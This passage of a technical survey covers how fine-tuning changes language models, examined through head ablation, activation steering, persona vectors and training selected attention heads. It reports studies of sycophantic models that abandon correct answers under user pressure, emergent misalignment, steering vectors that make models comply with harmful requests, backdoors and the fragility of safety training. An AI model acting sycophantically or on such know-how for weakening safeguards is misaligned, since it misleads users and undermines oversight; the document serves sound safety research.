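Both Lee and colleagues and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that fairly small internal changes can weaken the effects of safety training. The second paper attributes this to safety behaviour depending on a small subset of heads. It proposes switching off heads at random during training so that the model cannot rely on any particular few. It reports that doing so spread safety behaviour over more heads and made models more robust without harming their general performance. Training can therefore influence how concentrated a behaviour is. However, a model trained with heads missing should cope better when heads are missing, so its resistance to other kinds of disturbance is a stronger test of robustness.

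Spreading a behaviour across many heads does not always make it robust. Suppose a model refuses whenever its heads supply a total signal of at least 4. If three heads supply 2 each, losing two of them leaves 2, and the refusal fails. If 30 heads supply 0.2 each, losing two leaves 5.6, and the model still refuses. But if the 30 heads supply only 4.1 in total, split equally, losing any one of them leaves about 3.96, and the refusal fails.

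DPO's effect on toxic language may resemble that last case. The effect is spread over a huge number of neurons, yet Yang and colleagues argue that it only thinly masks what the model learned earlier. The amount by which the signal exceeds what the behaviour requires may matter as much as the number of components supplying it.

Unwanted behaviour can be easier to reduce when it is concentrated in a few attention heads. Developers could reduce Llama's sycophancy by changing a few heads, while in Gemma they would have to change more and would risk damaging other abilities.

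A behaviour could survive the loss of heads and still appear only in familiar situations. Switching off heads at random during training might not prevent this, because all the heads that carry the behaviour could depend on the same cue, such as a prompt that resembles the training examples. Comparing these heads in contexts with and without the behaviour would show whether their outputs change or later layers stop using those outputs.

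## What does activation steering show about a fine-tuned model?

Unlike disabling a head, which removes its contribution, activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers then observe how the model's behaviour changes. If a vector taken from a fine-tuned model gives the original model the same behaviour, some of the effect of fine-tuning may lie along that vector's direction.

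To make a steering vector, researchers usually collect activations from texts that show a behaviour and from texts that don't, then subtract the averages:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Researchers add αv at the same place in the model, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. They can instead find v by training a probe to separate the two sets of activations and using its weights.

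### Steering chosen heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues steered individual heads of LLaMA-7B. They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could separate true from false answers, and steered the top 48 of the 1,024. If zᵢ is a head's vector at token i just before the matrix W_O, the steered output is

head output at token i = W_O (zᵢ + ασθ)

Here θ is the truthful direction, with length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The researchers settled on α = 15, which pushes each head's activations far outside their normal range.

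They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always answers "I have no comment" scores zero. The table compares methods that each used about 40 of the questions.

| LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
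| Unchanged | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Head steering | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Examples and steering | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Steering and fine-tuning made the model about equally truthful. Steering scored higher overall because about 89% of the steered model's answers were informative, compared with 77% of the fine-tuned model's. But the training data was only 40 questions, and putting examples in the prompt beat both methods. Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, while fine-tuning did not.

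Steering raised the main score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%, using directions estimated from half of the questions. These results are from small models in 2023, so they matter now mainly for the method and its controls. In LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference between the average true and false activations gave a score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's weights and 31.2% for a random direction. Steering every head gave at most 35.4%, so steering fewer heads worked better. A comparison with 48 random heads would show how much it helped to choose the heads with probes.

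### What a constant vector can change

Multiplying out the formula shows what steering a head does:

W_O (zᵢ + ασθ) = W_O zᵢ + ασW_O θ

The second term is the same at every steered token, so steering a head adds a constant to the residual stream. Steering happens after the head has computed its attention weights, so it cannot change where the head attends at that token. The other heads in the layer receive the same input as before, so their patterns don't change either. At the next token, the head's pattern can change only if the model has generated a different word or the researchers have also steered an earlier layer.

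Li and colleagues point out that the constants from all the steered heads in a layer add up to one vector, which they can store in the model as a bias. Any other component that added the same vector at that point would have the same effect. Successful head steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the steered head normally produces the behaviour.

Later heads can change where they attend. Call the added constant b, and suppose that every token receives it. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of word order, a later head's score becomes

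new sᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + (W_Q b · kⱼ + qᵢ · W_K b + W_Q b · W_K b) / √d

Only the first added term depends on j, the token the head might read from. The other two shift every score in the row equally, so they cancel in the softmax. Adding a constant therefore changes where the head attends only by changing the query. An earlier layer that fine-tuning has changed can redirect a later head in the same way.

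The cancellation is not exact in practice. Many models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the other terms can vary with distance. These terms also don't cancel if researchers steer only some tokens, because only those tokens' keys shift.

The vector also affects the head's output through the values. It adds W_V b to each value, and because the attention weights sum to one, the head's output gains W_O W_V b regardless of the attention pattern. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined vectors that steer refusal and found that this route matters much more than the one through the attention weights. Freezing the attention weights changed the steering effect only a little, while blocking the vector's effect on the values changed it a lot.

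Researchers can also steer inside a head, before it computes its output. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, proved that a constant added to every value adds a constant to the head's output, and that a constant added to every key does nothing. A vector r added to the query with strength α changes the balance between any two tokens j and m:

new aᵢⱼ / new aᵢₘ = (aᵢⱼ / aᵢₘ) × exp(αr · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √d)

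Steering queries, values or both worked best in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so a head's output is not necessarily the best place to steer.

Query steering works only by moving attention, which can damage other abilities. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention in texts averaging about 250 tokens. Steering often drew attention away from these tokens. Preventing this entirely protected reasoning but removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues therefore removed only the parts of each steering vector that moved attention from the most-attended tokens to the rest. This made the losses on other tasks five to seven times smaller and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

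Steering the residual stream can also disturb attention. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) shows one example from Gemma-2-2B in which adding a vector at layer 10 sharply reduced how much tokens attended to themselves in later layers. A vector applied only to the prompt had a narrower effect.

### Using a vector to test what training did

To apply steering to fine-tuning, researchers can run both models on the same text and average the difference in their activations:

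δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

Adding δ to the original model tests whether this direction is enough to produce the new behaviour. Researchers can test whether the fine-tuned model depends on the direction by restoring the original value along that direction alone. This is similar to the exchange of Qwen3's thinking directions described earlier.

Setting the value to zero is a stronger intervention than restoring the original value. If the original model has a value of 3 along δ and the fine-tuned model has 5, restoring removes only the 2 that training added, while zeroing also removes the 3 that the original model was already using.

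If both tests succeed and random vectors of the same size fail, part of the training effect lies along δ. But training may not shift activations by the same amount on every text. Suppose it shifts them by 4 along some direction on medical questions and by nothing on other texts. If a quarter of the texts are medical, the average shift is 1. Adding 1 everywhere would be too weak on medical questions and would change other answers that training did not change.

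The steering strength, α, is another problem, because researchers can raise it until the model's behaviour changes. A vector at three times its measured size may produce a behaviour that fine-tuning produces through a different mechanism. A difference in the residual stream also does not identify which heads changed.

In some cases, though, a constant vector describes the effect of fine-tuning well. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning far beyond the training examples. In many cases, LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector. A LoRA update BAx can do this if Ax is nearly the same for every token, which is possible because activations share a large common component. Steering vectors trained from scratch had the same effect, even for backdoors, where a model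 is supposed to change its behaviour only when a trigger appears.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends this analysis to a model trained to write insecure code and another trained to play a word game. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering when it adds a constant along an existing direction. This is true by definition, so the important questions are how often fine-tuning does this and how much else it changes.

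### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Constant differences are easy to find after training on a narrow topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Some had been trained on false facts, such as bad instructions for baking cakes, and others to give harmful advice, hide a secret word or show a preference for cats. They averaged the difference in the residual stream at the middle layer, using only the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts.

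These differences revealed the training topic. When the researchers translated the differences at the most informative position into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that topic. When the cat-loving model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, adding the difference made it answer with "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers then gave the words and the steered answers to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With five further questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim in 91% of cases and specific details in 30%. An agent without the words and steered answers identified the broad aim in 39% of cases and specific details in 1%, even with 50 questions.

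This shows that the difference contains information about training, but not that it produces the behaviour in the original model, because Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models, which had already learned it. They also ran a causal test in which they restored the original model's values along δ, and this made three small models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. As a control, they repeated this along differences between random pairs of activations from the original model. This control is stricter than using random directions because the model is more likely to use those differences. It had almost no effect in two of the models and a somewhat larger effect in Gemma 3 1B.

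Restoring the values also improved predictions of ordinary text in the same two models. Minder and colleagues conclude that the constant is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by always giving text about cakes slightly more probability. Mixing in unrelated text supports this conclusion, since even one unrelated example for every ten training examples substantially weakened the traces, although in Llama-3.2-1B it also weakened the false facts.

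Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. A steering vector may therefore explain much of the effect of training on 40,000 documents about one subject, but far less of the effect of chat tuning. Many fine-tuning experiments use narrow training because it takes little compute and its effects are easy to see, so their results may make constant vectors seem more important than they usually are.

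### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Training on narrow harmful data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained on reckless medical advice may start to recommend crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Because the narrow training affects so many topics, it makes sense to look for a direction in the model's activations that is shared across them.

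Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the residual stream reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences and intervened on them at three layers.

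| Intervention | Effect on misalignment | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions throughout harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% of answers | 27.5% of answers |
| Remove them only after fine-tuning | Falls by 36% | Rises by 1.6% |
| Add them to the original model | 0.0% → 45.4% of answers at the highest usable strength | None |

Adding the directions is enough to produce misalignment. But the steered model became more misaligned than the fine-tuned one, so this test can't measure how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on these directions. Removing them after training is a closer measure, and it eliminated only about a third of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). The rest may come from other mechanisms, or the removal may have been incomplete.

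The fall to zero is larger but harder to interpret, because a model that could not use these directions during training also failed to learn the reckless advice. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have stopped the model from representing a bad adviser at all, which would explain both falls. Nadaf also notes that the random directions matched the real ones in number but not in how much of the model's activity they carried.

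In a further test, Nadaf stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from learning to write along these directions. Misalignment still reached 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Inherited change could explain this. If training altered what earlier layers wrote in other directions, later layers could have turned that into misalignment even if their own weights had not changed.

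There is stronger evidence that training on different kinds of harmful advice changes the model in nearly the same direction. For three versions trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, the directions of change had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's residual stream from that of a version trained on insecure code. Adding the difference to the original model made it comply with harmful requests on many unrelated subjects. Their main experiments added three times the measured difference, so they show more about what this direction can do than about its effect in the trained model.

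*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%, and that adding an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate. The paper infers that training had not rotated the honesty direction, but the vector could have lowered the rate even if it had. After a 60-degree rotation, for example, the original vector would still have a component along the new direction equal to half its length.

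### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to character traits such as sycophancy. To compute a vector, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and keep the answers that a judge model rates as successful. They then subtract the average residual-stream activations for the answers that avoid the trait from the average for those that show it. They use the vectors to change behaviour, monitor fine-tuning and screen training data.

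*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) used saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to find when these directions appear. Usable vectors emerged within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Of these three stages, DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors most. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how strongly the model responds to these directions more than it changed the directions themselves.

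However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Random directions in such a large space would have a similarity near 0, so the vectors are related. But only 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the later one. If both can steer the same trait, successful steering identifies a direction only roughly.

Researchers can also add a persona vector during fine-tuning, a technique called preventative steering. The vector already pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, so the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the training data. After training, they remove the vector. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on data that teaches models to hallucinate, or make things up. They steered one layer of the residual stream and measured how often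 each model carried out harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no steering → strongest steering (%) | Hallucination after strongest steering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 |

The vector affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination, the trait it was meant to control. Scores on general knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so the usual checks would have missed this. Part of the effect on refusal may have come from the vector preventing some of the damage caused by training on hallucination data. Without steering, the models trained on that data carried out far more harmful requests than the same models trained on sycophancy data.

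Preventative steering against sycophancy had mixed side effects on Llama's rate of harmful compliance, raising it from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and lowering it on another. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once, so small changes like this increase may be due to chance.

The study doesn't show whether steering is better during training or afterwards. Subtracting the vectors while the models ran pushed both traits below 6%, but Tang and colleagues did this in the original models, which already showed little of either trait. The subtraction also cut Llama's coherence to 40% in the hallucination test.

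### Steering a model's reasoning

Reasoning models often abandon an approach and try another, a behaviour called backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made vectors for backtracking and other behaviours, such as expressing uncertainty and testing examples. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in 500 solutions by three distilled R1 models according to behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the average activation over all the solutions from the average at the sentences with that label, then used gradients to choose a layer. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector to the residual stream made the behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common.

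These vectors were extracted from reasoning models and used to steer them. They show that a trained model has a direction that controls backtracking, but the base model may have had it too. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that the base model already had this direction.

The hybrid models described earlier, in which a base model writes the answer and a reasoning model chooses when to steer it, test this more directly. For these hybrids, Venhoff and colleagues trained each vector to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token wherever the two disagreed, instead of using average differences. The vectors reached a much lower error when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning than when it was trained by distillation. This is consistent with the accuracy results, in which the reinforcement learning hybrids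 recovered a larger share of the gap.

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) steers attention heads instead of the residual stream. It looks for heads whose activations distinguish ordinary reasoning steps from steps that contain words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Counting such words is a weak test of reasoning, since a steering vector could make "wait" more likely without changing the reasoning.

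Steering vectors can also replace fine-tuning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), reinforcement learning adjusts only the vectors and leaves the original weights fixed. On mathematics problems, this method performed almost as well as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and sometimes better. The paper presents this as evidence that the models already had the necessary skills. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features.

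*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) suggests that some of these gains involve very little new reasoning. A vector added after the last layer can't affect any head directly, because no heads come after it. Apart from the final normalisation, it raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such a vector worked largely by changing the first word of the answer. Adding that word to the prompt without steering reproduced a substantial part of the improvement.

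LoRA usually matched full fine-tuning in the cases where the trained vectors fell short. Unlike a constant vector, a LoRA update can vary what it adds from token to token, so the remaining improvement probably depends on responding to the text.

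## Can training only selected heads match full fine-tuning?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, but researchers can also train selected heads and freeze the rest of the model. This tests whether a skill depends on a few specific heads. If it does, training only those heads should be enough to teach the model the skill, and training the same number of other heads should not be.

Training only the selected heads usually works well, and often matches full fine-tuning. But training other heads instead, even randomly chosen ones, usually teaches the model much of the task too.

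### Ranking heads by their gradients

The largest test with reinforcement learning comes from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they compute each head's gradient norm, which is the length of the vector of derivatives of the loss L with respect to that head's weights. For a set of heads S, the norm is

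G(S) = √(Σₕ ‖∇ₕL‖²), with the sum over the heads h in S

If training takes very small steps and changes only the heads in S, the loss falls at the rate

−dL/dt = G(S)²

For a fixed number of heads, training those with the largest gradient norms lowers the loss fastest at first. Gradient descent moves each weight against its own derivative, so by the chain rule, each weight lowers the loss in proportion to that derivative squared. Suppose four heads have gradient norms of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Training the top two lowers the loss at an initial rate of 16 + 9 = 25, the highest of any pair, while training the bottom two lowers it at a rate of 4 + 1 = 5.

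The argument covers only the start of training, because gradients change as the weights move. Shi and colleagues estimate from curvature measurements that a set's average gradient norm usually stays between 0.5 and 3 times its initial value. Given this range, the theory guarantees which of two sets will learn faster only if their initial norms differ more than sixfold. The actual rankings were more stable, with 72% to 95% of the initial top half still in the top half at checks after 200 to 600 steps.

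### Top half, bottom half and random half

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics, programming and instructions whose requirements a program can check. The table shows accuracy on test problems similar to the training problems.

| Model and task | Before | Top half | Bottom half | Random half | All attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
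| 1.7B, instructions | 41.7 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 60.2 | 54.6 |
| 1.7B, programming | 53.7 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| 4B, mathematics | 42.4 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 58.2 |
| 4B, instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 63.9 | 59.2 |
| 4B, programming | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 66.4 |

Training the top half of the heads beat training all the weights in four of the six cases and came within about two points in the others. In the 4B model, those heads contain only about 12% of the weights. The comparison may somewhat favor training only the heads, because the researchers used a learning rate three times lower when they trained all the weights.

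The top half also beat the bottom half every time. Raising the bottom half's learning rate helped in some cases, but a gap generally remained. Still, the bottom half gained between 20% and 71% as much as the top half in every case. If the skills were located only in the top half, the bottom half should have gained almost nothing.

The random half beat the top half on mathematics in the 1.7B model, by 38.6% to 36.7%, and on a separate set of competition problems, by 79.2% to 76.7%. In the 4B model, it trailed the top half on every task. Each random result seems to come from one run, so it could easily be off by a few points. Over three runs of training all the attention weights, the standard deviation was 8.6 points on mathematics in the 4B model and 10.9 on programming in the 1.7B model. With that much variation, the top half's apparent advantage over training all the attention weights on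 mathematics is weak evidence of a real difference.

Part of the top half's advantage comes from which layers it covers. In one control, Shi and colleagues chose the top and bottom halves separately within each layer, so that both groups had the same number of heads in every layer. On instructions, the gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 3.8 in the 1.7B model and from 8.2 to 2.3 in the 4B model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, the gap grew from 16.4 points to 23.1. The top half chosen within each layer reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for the top half of the whole model, so a single ranking of all the heads was far from the best way to choose them.

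The rankings also varied little between tasks. The rank correlation between tasks was 0.88 to 0.96, not much lower than the 0.93 to 0.98 between different samples of the same task. Gradient norm therefore seems to identify heads that are easy to train on almost anything, rather than heads that specialise in mathematics or programming.

### Separate heads for successive tasks

A model that learns one task and then another often gets worse at the first, which is called forgetting. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each task its own heads. If training on task B changes only the heads in S, the loss on the earlier task A can change at a rate of at most

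G_A(S) × G_B(S)

where the subscript shows which task's loss the gradient comes from. The ideal heads for task B would have large gradients on B and small ones on A. But the rankings for different tasks are so similar that few heads can fit that description.

The researchers compared two ways of dividing the heads. The first assigns the top half to the earlier task and the bottom half to the later one. The second, called round-robin, alternates between the tasks, assigning each its highest-ranked remaining head. The table covers the first method. Each entry gives the change in the earlier task's score, in points, followed by the final score on the later task.

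| Model and order of tasks | Top half, then bottom half | All attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics then programming | −1.7, 56.1 | −3.1, 60.1 | −0.8, 58.5 |
| 1.7B, instructions then mathematics | −0.3, 30.5 | −0.1, 35.7 | −0.2, 36.1 |
| 4B, programming then instructions | −0.7, 53.1 | −10.3, 62.2 | −0.5, 56.0 |
| 4B, mathematics then instructions | +0.7, 53.6 | −4.1, 58.8 | −1.0, 59.0 |

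Dividing the heads prevented most of the forgetting that came from training all the attention weights, but it also reduced learning on the later task. In the first row, the programming score did not improve from 56.6, its value before that stage. Round-robin usually improved learning on the later task but sometimes increased forgetting. For programming followed by instructions, the programming score fell by 3.7 points.

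Training all the weights caused about as little forgetting as dividing the heads, and the model learned the later task better in all four cases. The lower learning rate used to train all the weights may explain why there was so little forgetting. If so, small updates may protect old skills about as well as separate heads do.

A better control experiment started from the same checkpoint and trained half the heads on the later task, either the unused heads or the ones that had learned the earlier task. On problems less like the training problems, training the unused heads preserved the earlier skill better in all five comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.6 points. On similar problems, it did so in only three of five. Training unused heads therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

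Shi and colleagues also reset the heads trained on the first task to their original weights after both stages of training. In the 4B model trained on mathematics and then instructions, the mathematics score fell by 17.4 points, back to about where it started, while the instructions score rose by 0.8. The mathematics loss is unsurprising, because only those heads had changed during mathematics training. The instructions result is more informative, because the later skill could have depended on the earlier changes.

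### Learning one vector for each head

In earlier work, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained only a constant vector for each selected head and left all the original weights frozen. The method resembles the head steering in *Inference-Time Intervention*, but training determines both the heads and the vectors. If z is a head's vector just before the matrix W_O, the two steps are

selection: z becomes (1 + A) ⊙ z

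final training: z becomes z + v

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. During selection, every head learns a vector A, and a penalty keeps most of the entries small. Yin and colleagues keep the heads with the longest A, discard all the A vectors, and train a vector v for each head they kept.

When applied to 10% of the heads in Llama 2-7B, LoFiT trains about 12,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million for LoRA. The model's average accuracy on a truthfulness test and two reasoning tasks was 74.1% with LoFiT and 72.6% with LoRA. With Gemma-7B, LoRA scored 1.2 points higher than LoFiT. These experiments used at most 500 training examples, which may favour methods with few trainable parameters. They did not include full fine-tuning.

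To test whether the choice of heads matters, Yin and colleagues trained vectors for 3% of the heads, chosen in different ways. Across three models and three tasks, LoFiT's heads averaged 73.4%, heads chosen by probes 71.9%, and random heads 69.4%. Without this training, the models averaged 38.5%, so random heads achieved 89% of LoFiT's gain. Much of that gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, since two of the tasks accepted only exact matches.

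Swapping heads between tasks gave better evidence of specialisation. On the truthfulness test and on questions about the consequences of an altered fact, heads selected for another task did significantly worse than heads selected for the task itself. The gap reached 10 points on the truthfulness test, and in Llama 2-13B the swapped heads could do worse than random ones. On questions about family relationships, it hardly mattered which task the heads were selected for.

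This can be consistent with the nearly identical rankings that Shi and colleagues found, because two rankings of several hundred heads can agree closely overall and still differ in their top 3%. The methods also train different things. LoFiT's vectors in one layer add up to a single constant, so the choice of heads determines which layers receive a constant and which directions it can take. A good result doesn't show that the selected heads attend to anything relevant to the task.

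### Pinpoint tuning against sycophancy

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) selected heads by their causal effect. They studied chat models that abandon correct answers when a user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Using path patching, they replaced each head's output with its output when the user agreed, then checked whether the model became less likely to begin with an apology. About 4% of the heads had a notable effect. Disabling the heads with the largest effects in Llama-2-13B Chat cut the share of answers with an apology from 100% to 18%.

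They then trained only the 64 strongest heads, a method they call supervised pinpoint tuning. The training examples taught the model to defend its right answers and correct its wrong ones.

| Llama-2-13B Chat | Stands by its answer (%) | Keeps correct answers (%) | GSM8K mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| LoRA on the whole network | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |
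| 64 selected heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | not reported |

Training only the selected heads slightly outperformed full fine-tuning and did not reduce the mathematics score. But training random heads achieved 81% of the selected heads' gain in keeping correct answers, and the resulting model stood by its answers almost as often as the fully fine-tuned model did. Path patching therefore identified better heads to train, but other heads could also learn the behaviour. The choice of random heads also mattered, since their scores in the first column had a standard deviation of 7.4 points over five repetitions.

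LoRA on the whole network preserved the model's mathematical ability at least as well as pinpoint tuning did, so the choice of heads may not be what preserved it. The comparison with full fine-tuning was also unequal, since that run lasted 120 steps and pinpoint tuning lasted 240.

Pinpoint tuning did little to reduce another kind of sycophancy. When users stated views on philosophy, politics and language research, the share of answers that matched the user's view fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Full fine-tuning did about as badly, at 80.7%. This fits the later finding by Chen, Ying and colleagues that stated opinions and bare objections affect a model through different heads.

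A new test of pinpoint tuning raises doubts about how well it generalises. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) applied it to 32 heads of SmolLM3-3B, using LoRA and true-or-false questions. With the prompt used in training, the rate at which the user's opinion changed the model's answer fell from 24% to 3%. With a different prompt, which also asked the model to predict how often its other sampled answers would agree, the rate was 19%, and accuracy was 15 points lower than before training even when the user gave no opinion.

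Supervised LoRA training that was not restricted to selected heads left the rate at only 1% to 2% with either prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning 32 heads on one format taught behaviour that did not transfer. That is plausible, but they tested one small model and did not train randomly chosen heads for comparison, so the problem could be training so few heads or training these particular ones.

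Other researchers have since looked for sycophancy elsewhere. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selects and trains MLP neurons, which Chen and colleagues kept frozen in their main method. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* uses probes and finds the clearest signal in a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues list further candidates, including heads that detect errors and late layers where a user's opinion overrides the model's knowledge. These studies do not all measure the same behaviour, but together they make it unlikely that sycophancy has a single location.

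### Using circuits to decide where to train

Fine-tuning can also concentrate on selected layers without freezing the rest. In their study of arithmetic, which found that circuits' connections changed more than their components, Wang and colleagues used those changes to decide how much of a LoRA update each layer should get. Their method, CircuitLoRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model once and find its circuit before and after.
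2. Add up the changes in connection scores for each layer.
3. Call the five layers with the largest totals critical.
4. Train again from the original model, with a higher LoRA rank in the critical layers.

They compared this with ordinary LoRA and with giving the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers. The table shows their results averaged over nine arithmetic tasks in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers.

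| Method | Trained parameters, relative to the model's size | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 87.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 86.3 |
| Rank 32 in five random layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 84.8 |
| Rank 32 in five critical layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 88.7 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 88.5 |
| Rank 64 in five random layers, 32 elsewhere | 1.42% | 87.3 |
| Rank 64 in five critical layers, 32 elsewhere | 1.42% | 89.7 |

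Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.46% over standard LoRA. This matches the difference in percentage points at the lower ranks, but at the higher ranks the difference is 1.2 points. The comparison with random layers is better evidence that the choice of layers matters. The selected layers outperform random ones by 4.0 points at the lower ranks and 2.4 points at the higher ranks.

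Differences in learning rate may explain some of the improvement. On number sequences, the critical layers were trained at twice the learning rate of ordinary LoRA at the lower ranks, and this task accounted for 40% of the total gain. The paper lists no separate learning rates for the random-layer version, so it is unclear whether that version had the same advantage. The method also trains every layer, so it can't show that training only five layers is enough.

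CircuitLoRA has a practical drawback because researchers must first fine-tune the model to learn how to fine-tune it better. For problems that combine two operations, Wang and colleagues avoided this extra round of fine-tuning by choosing layers from the circuits of the separate operations. This method reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% with the combined task's own circuit, 62.3% with random layers and 61.1% with rank-16 LoRA.

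Mishra fine-tuned GPT-2 small to summarize news, applying LoRA only to layers 2, 3 and 5. The summaries were scored with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. For single-word overlap, LoRA on the selected layers scored 0.182, compared with 0.148 for standard LoRA and 0.186 for full fine-tuning.

Standard LoRA was an unusually weak baseline here. On pairs of words it scored 0.050, below the 0.057 of the untrained model, so something probably went wrong in its training. Mishra also changed the learning rate for the selected layers and trained them with a batch size of 16, for six passes through the data instead of ten. If standard LoRA used the paper's general batch size of 32, the selected layers still received about 20% more updates. The experiment didn't compare these layers with three others, so it gives little support to the claim that they contain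 a summarisation circuit.

### Heads that can learn and heads that change

Ordinary fine-tuning may not change a head much, even if that head can learn the task when trained alone. Suppose a model's score on a task is 2u + v, where u and v are the outputs of two heads, and training needs to raise the score by 2.

| Heads trained | Change in u | Change in v | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, by gradient descent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
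| Only the head that produces u | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the head that produces v | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Either head can learn the whole task alone, so training one successfully doesn't show that the skill is located there. It also doesn't show what happens in ordinary training, where both heads change. Ranking the heads by gradient would correctly identify u as the head that learns faster, but it wouldn't show that v is irrelevant.

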